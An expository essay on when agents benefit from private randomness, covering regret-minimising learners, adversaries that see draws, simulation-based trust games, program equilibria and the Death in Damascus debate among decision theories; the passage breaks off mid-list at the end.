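Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, calls the maximin guarantee a safety property and notes that it doesn't carry over to games where both sides can gain. His example of a player who needed this guarantee is the poker professional Annie Duke. Whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well, he adapted faster, so she switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss and beat him.

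A safe mix can do worse than necessary against weaker opponents. With the ¾ mix, the guard loses 0.75 on average even to an attacker that always goes for site 1, which the guard could stop every time by staying there. But if it does, the attacker may notice and switch to site 2. Since the two players meet many times, the guard could try to learn from the attacker's past choices without becoming predictable itself.

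### Learning without becoming predictable

Suppose a learner chooses between two options in each of T rounds. In every round, an adversary makes one option right and the other wrong, and the learner incurs a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong one. After choosing, the learner finds out which option was right.

An adversary that knows a deterministic learner's program can work out its next choice and make that option wrong, so the learner is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two options is wrong in each round, so the better one is wrong at most T/2 times. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that with K options, any deterministic algorithm can be wrong in all T rounds while the best fixed option is wrong at most T/K times.

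Private random bits remove most of this disadvantage. The standard method is exponential weights, or Hedge. Every option starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, so options with larger total losses end up with smaller weights. The learner then draws its next choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

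The usual measure of success is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed option. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the expected regret of exponential weights is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/2.

The first term comes from learning slowly and the second from overreacting. The best choice of η makes the bound √(2T ln K), which is about 118 for two options and 10,000 rounds. The book leaves a tighter analysis as an exercise. The standard version of that analysis replaces ηT/2 with ηT/8, which lowers the bound for two options to √((T ln 2)/2), or about 59.

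Suppose η = 0.0235 and the adversary always makes the option with the larger weight wrong, or the first option if the weights are equal. A learner that always picks the option with the larger weight, and breaks ties the same way, is wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one that draws each option with probability proportional to its weight is wrong about 5,029 times on average. Each option is wrong 5,000 times, so drawing at random reduces the regret from 5,000 to about 29.

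The guard can use this method without working out its maximin mix. It can lose up to 3 per attack, so the bound on its expected regret triples to about 177 over 10,000 attacks, or less than 0.02 per attack. For any sequence of attacks, always protecting the better of the two sites would have kept the average loss to 0.75 or less, so the guard's expected loss is at most 0.77 per attack. If the attacker always goes for site 1, the guard learns to stay there and loses less than 0.02 per attack on average, compared with 0.75 for the maximin mix.

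### What the adversary sees between rounds

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round. It may know the learner's program, but it can't react to the draws. An adaptive adversary sets the losses for each round after seeing the learner's earlier choices. The bound of 59 holds against both, because neither sees the current draw.

*Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) notes that regret is a much clearer benchmark against an oblivious adversary than against an adaptive one. An adaptive adversary might have set quite different losses if the learner had stuck to one option, so the best fixed option's recorded total may not be what the learner would have lost by sticking to it.

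The bound fails if the adversary sees the current draw. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call such an adversary anticipatory. They trace the failure to a step in the usual proof that equates the learner's expected loss in a round with the weighted average of the options' losses. The two are equal only if the losses don't depend on the draw. An anticipatory adversary makes the learner's chosen option the wrong one, so the learner loses 1 every round even though the weighted average is about ½. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

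Pokutta and Xu found this mistake in published work on robust optimisation, the search for solutions that hold up under the worst data. In one method from 2015, a randomised algorithm proposes data, and a second player sees the draw and computes the best solution to it. The method's theorem implies that the average of these solutions should score nearly 1 in the worst case on Pokutta and Xu's small test problem. The average actually scores −0.2 or lower, while a simple alternative guarantees 0.

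They also point out that a learner that can play the weighted average has no random draw to hide. This works for a numerical forecast, for example. It would also work for a guard force that could put three quarters of its guards at site 1 and the rest at site 2, if protection were proportional to the number of guards. Such a force would lose 0.75 on average even if the attacker were watching. A single guard has to be in one place, so it needs private random bits.

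Past draws can reveal nearly as much as the current one if they determine the agent's present situation. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms*, studied algorithms that must answer each request before seeing the next. They found the power of randomisation against an adaptive adversary "severely limited", because a deterministic algorithm can efficiently simulate a randomised one.

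Seeing an agent's past random choices can help an adversary if those choices have lasting effects. Suppose a program makes room in a computer's fast memory by discarding pages at random. An adversary that sees which pages are discarded can keep requesting one of them, whereas an oblivious adversary knows only the probabilities. Exponential weights don't have this weakness, because the learner can choose either option in every round, whatever it chose before.

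### When low regret is the wrong aim

In a zero-sum game, low regret protects the agent's average payoff, but that isn't true of every problem with a predictor. In an appendix on randomisation, Oesterheld and colleagues describe cases where pursuing low regret lowers the agent's reward.

One of their problems, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, has two options. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent has a regret of ½ whichever option it takes. If it takes the first, it gets ½ when it could have had 1, and if it takes the second, it gets 0 when it could have had ½.

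Random bits that are independent of the rewards can reduce the average regret to zero. Suppose the agent takes the second option with probability q, and the predictor decides the payment by running the program once with fresh bits. The second option then pays 1 − q on average. At q = ½, both options are worth ½ and the average regret is zero. But the agent earns more at q = ¼, where it averages ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ¾ = 0.5625. Its average regret there is 0.1875, because the second option is worth 0.75 and the agent takes it only a quarter of the time. Taking it more often would reduce its value.

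The conflict is starker in Oesterheld and colleagues' variant of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 is worth ¼ + p/2 and option 2 is worth p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

which rises with p and is highest at p = 1, where the agent earns ¾. The regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimises its regret therefore always takes option 2 and earns ¼, the smallest reward possible.

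Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice. An adversary would need the agent's source code, its exact machine state and the exact content of any random input to predict its choices. They still do not treat randomising as a requirement of rationality, partly because of the Newcomb variant and partly because an agent could have no independent random bits available.

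### Can a mix be strictly better?

Zollman sets out a simple argument that a rational agent never needs to randomise, and concludes that mixing is difficult to justify. An agent with fixed beliefs about its opponent can work out the expected payoff of each action. The expected payoff of a mix is the weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so a mix is never better than its best action. It is equally good only if all the actions the agent might draw have the same expected payoff.

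In the two-site game, suppose the guard believes that the attacker will pick site 1 with probability 0.3. The guard then loses 0.7 on average by protecting site 1 and 0.9 by protecting site 2. Protecting site 1 with probability ¾ gives an expected loss of 0.75, so the guard should always protect site 1. The mix does as well as the better choice only if the attacker picks site 1 with probability exactly ¼, in which case every mix does equally well.

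Zollman also objects that if an agent strictly prefers a mix to one of its components and the draw selects that component, the agent will then consider itself worse off. It would prefer not to have seen the result, and would like to draw again.

An opponent who models the agent adapts to the agent's strategy. If the guard always protects site 2, the attacker goes to site 1 and the guard loses 3. If the guard always protects site 1, it loses 1. If it protects site 1 with probability ¾, it loses 0.75 on average, which is better than either. The sceptic's weighted average of 1 and 3 would be 1.5. The guard does lose that much on average if the attacker sees the draw, because the attacker can then go to whichever site is unprotected. An attacker that knows only the mix has to choose a site without knowing which one is protected.

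Both arguments are valid, but in different situations. If nothing the guard does now can affect the attacker's choice, and the guard has good evidence of what that choice is, the sceptic is right and the guard should take the best action against it. The reply applies if the attacker's choice depends on the guard's policy. For example, the guard may have to write standing orders that an informant will pass to the attacker. The orders then affect the attacker's choice, so even CDT strictly prefers the ¾ mix. A player may also be in this position if the opponent thinks further ahead or has learned the player's habits over many games, as Seidel had with Duke.

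Zollman's objection about drawing again depends on whether the opponent can still read the agent's mind after the draw. He too discusses Death in Damascus, where a man tosses a coin to avoid Death. The man has no reason to regret the result if Death can read his mind only before the toss. But if Death can still read it afterwards, the man will want to toss again as soon as he knows where he is going, so the coin doesn't help. Similarly, the guard shouldn't look at its draw while the attacker can still find out what it has seen.

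A mix can be strictly better than any fixed choice even when nobody is predicting the agent. Zollman retells a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about an absent-minded driver who should turn off after the second of two identical barns. He can't remember, when he reaches a barn, whether he has already passed one. Turning at the first barn is worth 0, turning at the second is worth 3, and never turning is worth 1.

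If the driver always turns, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. Turning with probability ¼ at each barn gives him ¾ × ¼ × 3 + ¾ × ¾ × 1 = 1⅛. The sceptic's averaging fails here because the driver applies the same policy twice. A driver who always abandoned this plan on reaching a barn would turn at the first one every time and get nothing. He may be tempted to abandon it because, by Zollman's calculation, there is a 3/7 chance that he is at the second barn, which makes turning worth 9/7.

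Zollman also argues that the agent benefits from being unpredictable to others, and that randomising is only one way to achieve this. He takes an example from a 1949 paper on poker by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. In a simplified version, two players each put $1 in the pot. One player's card, a number y between 0 and 1, is face up. The other player, the bettor, holds a hidden card x, drawn uniformly from the same range. The bettor can bet $2 or check, the player with the face-up card can match a bet or fold, and the higher card wins.

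If the face-up card is 0.5, the bettor should bet with every winning card and bluff with half of the losing ones. It could toss a coin whenever it holds a losing card, or it could bluff whenever x is below 0.25 and check whenever x is between 0.25 and 0.5. The second method is a pure strategy. The bettor can even announce it in advance, because the opponent doesn't know x and so still can't tell a bluff from a winning card.

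The economist John Harsanyi later showed that small private differences in payoffs can replace deliberate randomizing in most games. In matching pennies, each player might have a slight secret preference for heads or tails that varies from game to game. Each picks the better side, but the choice looks like a coin toss to the other player.

These examples show that an agent doesn't have to toss a coin if it has other private information. The hidden card serves the same purpose as private random bits. Zollman reports that poker writers also suggest basing decisions on things like how long a player has been at the table, which works as long as opponents haven't discovered the rule. A predictor that can read the agent's program will know the rule, and may also know how long the agent has been at the table. The hidden card or a privately tossed coin would still protect the agent.

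### How two agents can model each other

So far, only one side has modelled the other. If both try to simulate each other, they may never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers matching pennies between two programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

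If both programs are deterministic, a better prediction method wouldn't help, because the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies and one program could always do better by switching. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the same difficulty in rock-paper-scissors to the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true").

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs can't. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle answers yes if the probability that M returns 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. They call the oracle reflective because M may consult the same oracle.

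The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always return 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would answer no and the program would always return 1. The only consistent probability is exactly ½, which requires the oracle to answer yes half the time.

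An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, numbered 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

and asks the oracle whether this program returns 1 more than half the time. The program can refer to the opponent, because the agent never has to run it. The answer is yes if action 1 is better on average and no if action 0 is better, and the agent acts accordingly. This is an agent that follows CDT.

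When two such agents play matching pennies, the oracle gives each a best response to the other, so the only consistent probabilities are those of the game's one equilibrium, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that the oracle's answers are consistent exactly when the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

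This result also fits the sceptic's argument, because none of these agents prefers to randomise. Each is indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answer to a tied question determines what it does. Fallenstein and colleagues relate this to the idea that a choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. Against an accurate predictor that wants the coins to differ, flipping a coin is ratifiable but playing heads isn't, since an agent sure of playing heads should expect the predictor to play tails.

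An agent can use the oracle to learn an opponent's mix but not its draw. It can narrow down the opponent's probability as closely as it likes by asking first about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. But Fallenstein and colleagues assume that every call to the oracle is independent, even if the question is the same. An agent that repeats its opponent's question therefore gets a fresh random answer and learns nothing about the one its opponent received. If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, the agent could learn its opponent's draw by repeating the question.

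The players don't need to know each other's strategies at the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies players who begin with beliefs spread over every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle could follow. Each player gives some probability, however small, to its opponents' actual strategies, which is called having a grain of truth. In endlessly repeated games with known payoffs, including matching pennies, such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles and a new variant, the reflective universal inductor, to the same problem for agents that also predict their own behaviour.

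No ordinary program can answer all the questions put to a reflective oracle. Agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power, which Demski and Garrabrant consider a major limitation. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate a suitable oracle by making successive guesses that converge on the right probabilities. But the program can't compute how close its current guess is, so an agent with a deadline can't know whether it has run the program long enough.

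## Checking whether unpredictability will cost the agent trust

The guard and the attacker have directly opposed interests, so the guard has good reason to hide its random draws. But when two sides could both gain by cooperating, private random bits can hurt the agent that holds them, because the other side may cooperate only with an agent it can predict.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with two players, Alice and Bob. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay a fixed cost to simulate it before deciding how to deal with it. The robot could be any program, and simulation stands for any way of predicting it. In pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns which action the robot will randomly choose, while in mixed-strategy simulation she learns only the probability of each action.

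Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, which picks each action with probability ⅓ using an internal random number generator. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the probabilities are equal, which doesn't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the robot's next action and wins every time. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the action. Bob made his random choice before Alice simulated the robot, so only random bits that the robot draws for itself can stay private.

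### Trust when Alice can see the draw

In the paper's trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which would earn a profit of $40,000. If she lends the money, the robot can split the profit with her or steal the loan. The table lists Alice's payoff first, then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
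| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him. She therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for a simulation that reveals the draw. If she always simulated, Bob would always cooperate. She would then do better to save the money and trust him blindly, but he would respond by defecting. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. If Bob defects with probability d, blind trust exposes Alice to an average loss of $100,000 × d that simulation would prevent. This equals the price of simulation when d = 0.02. If Alice simulates with probability s, Bob earns $20,000 from a cooperating robot and an average of $100,000 × (1 − s) from a defecting one. These are equal when s = 0.8. Alice averages 0.98 × $20,000 − $2,000 = $17,600, and Bob averages $20,000.

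Halving the cost of simulation would reduce Bob's defection rate to 1 percent. Alice would still simulate four times in five, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that pure-strategy simulation, at a low enough cost, creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides in a broad class of trust games, those in which both sides would gain if Bob could commit to a single action in advance. The proof excludes some games with ties. The old equilibrium also remains, because Alice has no reason to simulate a robot that she is sure will defect.

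### Trust when Alice can see only the mix

If Bob's robot has private random bits, Alice can learn at most the probability p that it will cooperate. Trusting it is then worth

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

to her, which is positive if p is above 100/120, or 83.3 percent.

This gives Bob a reason to lower p, the probability that his robot cooperates. A robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time earns him slightly more than one that always cooperates, and Alice is unlikely to withhold her trust over a 1 percent risk. To recover the $2,000 she spent on simulation, she needs p to be at least 102/120, or 85 percent. But once she has the result, she has already spent that money whether or not she trusts the robot, so she will still trust one that cooperates 83.3 percent of the time. Bob averages $33,300 from such a robot if she trusts it.

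Alice gains nothing on average from trusting it, and loses $2,000 on average if she simulated it first. If the robot is below the threshold, she walks out and also loses $2,000. She therefore never simulates, Bob's robot defects, and the outcome is the same as at the start. The private bits have cost Bob the $20,000 he would have averaged if Alice could see his draws.

Bob could avoid this problem by sending a robot with no source of private bits. Leaving the bits unused isn't enough, because he would want to use them as soon as he expected Alice to trust a robot at the threshold. Alice has to know that the robot has no such source before she decides whether to simulate it.

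Alice could also rescue the deal if she could commit to a stricter rule, such as walking out on any robot she finds cooperating less than 95 percent of the time. By the earlier calculation, Bob would then send a robot that cooperates 95 percent of the time in 98 percent of cases, and one that always defects in the rest. Alice would average about $11,700 and Bob $24,000. The collapse in the paper depends on the assumption that Alice always takes the best action available after simulating, so she can't make a threat she wouldn't want to carry out.

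### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation can work without such a commitment if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. In a variant of the game, she can trust the robot partially by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. If the robot then cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 10. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

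Partial trust is worth 35p − 25 to Alice, so full trust is better for her if 120p − 100 is greater than 35p − 25. This requires p to be above 75/85, or 88.2 percent. (The paper prints this threshold as 88.3 percent and the earlier one as 83.5 percent, both through slips in the arithmetic.)

Bob now has a reason not to go below 88.2 percent. At that point he averages $29,400 from full trust, but below it Alice switches to partial trust and his average drops to $11,800. Trusting a robot at the threshold is worth $5,900 to Alice, which is more than a simulation costs.

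A longer version of the paper (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) contains a formula for the resulting equilibrium. If simulation costs $2,000, Bob sends the 88.2 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, or 31 percent, and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Alice profits in this equilibrium as long as simulation costs less than about $4,760.

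Bob and Alice would both still do better if she could see the draw. The equilibrium with averages of $17,600 and $20,000 also exists in this variant, so Bob's private bits cost him $2,800 and Alice $14,200.

### Where seeing the mix helps

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides if the robot observes Alice's choice before acting. They assume that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. In the partial-trust game, a robot that could recognise partial trust could always defect in response to it, and respond to full trust by cooperating just often enough to make full trust worth nothing to Alice. She would again have no reason to simulate. The result also applies to the basic trust game, because the robot has a decision to make only if Alice trusts it.

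They identify two classes of games in which seeing the mix does help. The first generalises the partial-trust game. Some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, and Bob must value full trust highly enough. Partial trust meets the first condition because its ratio is 10/25, while full trust's is 20/100. Lending half the money on the same terms would not meet it, because Alice could gain 10 or lose 50, which is the same ratio as full trust.

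The other class combines trust with coordination. Alice and Bob have to pick the same venture before the question of trust arises, and they prefer different ventures. In the paper's example, the only equilibrium without simulation is for both to stay out and get a payoff of 1 each. If simulating Bob reduces Alice's payoff only slightly, there is another equilibrium in which Bob usually picks Alice's favourite venture and occasionally his own. Alice then has a reason to simulate him, to find out which one he will pick. Her average payoff is nearly 10 and his is about 21.7. The result requires Bob to lose heavily if they pick the same venture and Alice then walks out, because this deters him from cheating outright.

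Sometimes cooperation is possible only if the simulated side keeps its draws private. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100, after which Bob protects his share with a random four-letter password. Alice won't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends her to jail. If she could simulate his draw, she would learn the password and steal the money. Bob would foresee this and refuse to join, and both would miss out on the 100. Mixed-strategy simulation does no harm here, because Alice would learn only that he picks passwords at random. The 2025 paper adds a password to the partial-trust game to construct a case where seeing the mix helps both sides but seeing the draw doesn't.

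Being predictable can also give an agent leverage. In another game from the 2023 paper, the simulator normally gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. If the simulator is certain to simulate, the simulated player can commit to an action that would otherwise be a mistake, and the simulator has to adapt. Before the deduction for simulating, the simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2. In zero-sum games, however, the simulated player never gains from letting the simulator see its random draws.

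Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium better for both sides is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every game. But small games like those above are easy to work out by hand.

The model also assumes that neither player controls the cost of simulation, although in practice Bob could make his robot easier or harder to analyse. It assumes that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour, which lets him stop exactly at the threshold. If she broke them against him, he would stop a fraction of a percent higher and she would still not recover her $2,000. Finally, it assumes that simulation is perfectly reliable, that the robot can't tell it is being simulated, and that Bob can't swap the robot afterwards. If any of these last three assumptions fails, Alice has less reason to trust what she sees, whether or not the robot has private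 bits.

### Programs that simulate each other

So far only Alice can look, but in an open-source game, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only its own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also defines a mixed version, in which players choose their programs at random, as Bob did with his three robots.

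Such programs can cooperate by simulating each other, but they need a way to avoid simulating forever. A program Oesterheld proposed in 2019 uses random bits to stop. With a small probability ε it cooperates at once, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates at once, and every program before it in the chain copies that action. If ε is 0.1, the chain has nine simulations on average.

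The method fails with three players, because each simulation may start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program control the random bits that its simulated opponents receive, so that every chain of simulations gets shorter at each step. How much cooperation this allows depends on whether the programs share their random bits.

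If all the programs can read one shared random sequence, they can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Each program also has private bits. If it reads them in a simulation, the simulating program sees a special mark in place of the action, and the others can punish the program that read them. This punishment resembles Nozick's penalty for randomising in Newcomb's problem, but here it has a clear purpose, which is to keep the players predictable to one another.

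Some cooperation becomes impossible when agents have only independent random bits. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing their gold. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. If the first pirate alone defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can enforce an equal split of 9 each if they both hire a lawyer, but one lawyer can't stop a defection.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾. The other two simulate it with their own bits, so each sees a defection three quarters of the time, independently of what the first pirate really does and of what the other sees. The defection depends on a bit that stays the same throughout each partner's nested simulations, so looking at more of them doesn't improve the odds. Both partners hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages

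9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75.

If they punish him by defecting instead, he averages 10.66, so he gains by cheating either way. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared bits, programs relying only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here, given a mild condition that rules out programs that punish others by never halting. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) reaches a result similar to their result for shared bits by letting players observe the same simulation together, which makes a single encounter equivalent to a repeated game.

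Independent bits are enough in some two-player games. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, who receives $6 and can return $4 or nothing. Suppose the second player's program keeps everything with probability q. If the first player's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, the second player averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. This is $2.25 at q = ¼, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the first player's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, the average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is never above $2, so the second player no longer gains by sometimes keeping everything.

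The same calculation for Alice and Bob gives (1 − q)ᵏ(20 + 80q) for a program that requires k cooperative runs, and four runs are enough to remove Bob's incentive to shave. This works even though Bob's bits are private, because he can read the rule in Alice's program and she can't relax it after seeing the result. It also relies on simulation being free, because if each run cost money, Alice would again be tempted to trust Bob without simulating him.

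### When to give up privacy

An agent can decide by comparing its payoffs when the other side sees nothing, sees only the agent's mix, or sees both the mix and the draw. The table gives these payoffs for four games, assuming that simulation takes few resources and that the players reach the agent's best equilibrium. In the last three games, the agent is Bob and the amounts are in the units used above.

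| Game | Other side sees nothing | Sees the mix | Sees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Trust game | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Trust game with partial trust | 0 | 17.2 | 20 |
| Joint business with a password | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agent should reveal no more than it needs to reach the highest figure in its row. In matching pennies, it should hide its draws, but the minimax theorem implies that it can safely reveal its mix. In the basic trust game, it has to reveal its draw unless the other side can bind itself to a strict rule. In the partial-trust game, revealing only the mix secures most of the gain, which is useful if the agent has other reasons to hide its draws.

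An agent may need to be predictable in one choice and unpredictable in another. Bob should let Alice predict whether his robot will repay her, but not guess his password, so he should use separate sources of bits for the two. He should also consider who else will see what he reveals, since a thief could exploit the same forecast Alice needs.

Giving up private randomness helps only if the other side can verify that the agent has done so before deciding whether to trust it. Methods for checking a random draw afterwards can expose cheating, but they don't tell Alice in advance what Bob's robot will do. If Bob can't show that his robot has no hidden source of random bits, Alice should assume it has one.

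## Deciding whether an unpredictable coin is worth its price

An agent can't carry out a mixed strategy without private random bits. If it has none and someone offers to sell it a source, it has to decide what the bits are worth, and the answer depends on which of the main theories of rational choice it follows.

Most of the debate concerns the Death in Damascus story, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus runs into Death, who looks surprised and then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death's appointment book is based on highly accurate predictions made weeks earlier, and a person dies only if the book lists the city he is in.

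Suppose the man knows all this. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer, but if he expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, uses the story to illustrate choices that undermine themselves. The problem is structured like matching pennies, so he could survive half the time by flipping a private coin.

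In "Dicing with Death" (2014), by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay a small fee for a coin toss that will choose between the two. Death can foresee whether he will buy the toss but not how it will land. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the man values his life at $1,000, travel is free and the coin costs $1. If he doesn't buy it, Death always predicts his choice correctly.

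### What EDT and CDT would pay

EDT compares the payoffs the man should expect given each choice. Whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, Death is there and he gets $0. If he buys the coin, he survives half the time and gets ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying the coin, as it would at any price below $500.

CDT starts from the fact that the appointment is already in the book. Let d be the man's probability that the book says Damascus. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − d) dollars and fleeing is worth 1,000d. These add up to $1,000 whatever d is, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin sends him to each city half the time, so its value is

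½ × 1,000(1 − d) + ½ × 1,000d − 1 = 499.

CDT and EDT both assign a value of $499 to buying the coin, but CDT always assigns a higher value to one of the free options. Lowering the price doesn't change this, because when the predictor's action is fixed, a random mix of options is never better than the best option in it.

Death doesn't have to be perfect for the theories to disagree. If Death foresees an outright choice of city with probability r, EDT values each free option at 1,000(1 − r) dollars. The most it would pay for the coin is therefore

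500 − 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000(r − ½) dollars.

This limit is $490 if Death is right 99 percent of the time and $100 if Death is right 60 percent of the time. CDT's limit is zero in both cases.

### How FDT treats the predictor

Soares and Levinstein use the coin to argue for a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They suppose that Death predicts the man by running a copy or near copy of his decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "stay", so does the copy, and Death goes to Damascus and the man gets $0. If it outputs "flee", they meet in Aleppo. If it outputs "buy the coin", Death learns only that the man will toss a coin and has to guess where he will go. Buying is therefore worth $499, and the man should buy.

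The same reasoning leads FDT to one-box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, but the two theories disagree in a blackmail case from Soares and Levinstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter in only two cases: the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. If the house has termites, she loses the million either way. If it doesn't, a homeowner who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses nothing.

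FDT is incomplete, however. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, and a function that returns "buy" for a given input can't return anything else for that input. To assess "stay", the man has to ask what would be true if the function returned "stay", which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of these logical counterfactuals, and that no full theory exists. FDT also needs a measure of how similar two procedures are, since Death may be using only an approximation of the man's. Neither gap matters much if Death runs an exact copy of the man's procedure. But if Death knows only some of the man's habits, FDT doesn't yet specify how much a different decision would have changed the forecast.

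Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add an option that every standard version rejects. The man can climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 to him if Death is waiting there, because he will get to talk to the gods, and −$1 if Death is elsewhere. Wherever Death is, Olympus is worse than either city, so CDT rules it out and the man dies with $0. EDT and FDT recommend the climb, which is worth $500 to him. Tossing a free private coin to choose between the cities would also be worth $500.

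### Deliberation that ends in indecision

Defenders of CDT reply that these calculations stop too early. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's changing inclinations give it new evidence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the model as a rule for how fast an inclination changes. In this problem it says that

dP(flee)/dt ∝ U(flee) − U(stay),

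so the man becomes more inclined to flee for as long as fleeing looks better.

Soares and Levinstein consider a version where fleeing costs $1. The man starts 90 percent sure he will stay, so he thinks Death is 90 percent likely to be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. As he becomes more inclined to flee, he also becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and the gap narrows. It closes when he is 50.05 percent inclined to stay and both options are worth $499.50.

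If travel is free, he ends up exactly undecided between the cities. Buying the coin is not one of the options he is still considering then, because those options must look equally good to him and the coin is always worth at least a dollar less than the better city.

Philosophers who accept this model disagree about what the man should do next. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) contrasts Harper's view that he should act as a chance device whose probabilities match his final inclinations with James Joyce's view that he may pick either city or choose between them at random by any method. Frank Arntzenius, as Soares and Levinstein read him, holds that CDT settles only what the man should believe, not what he should do. Something still has to break the tie between the cities, and whether the man survives depends on whether Death can foresee how it breaks.

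The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, separates four cases on this basis. Here they are with Soares and Levinstein's numbers:

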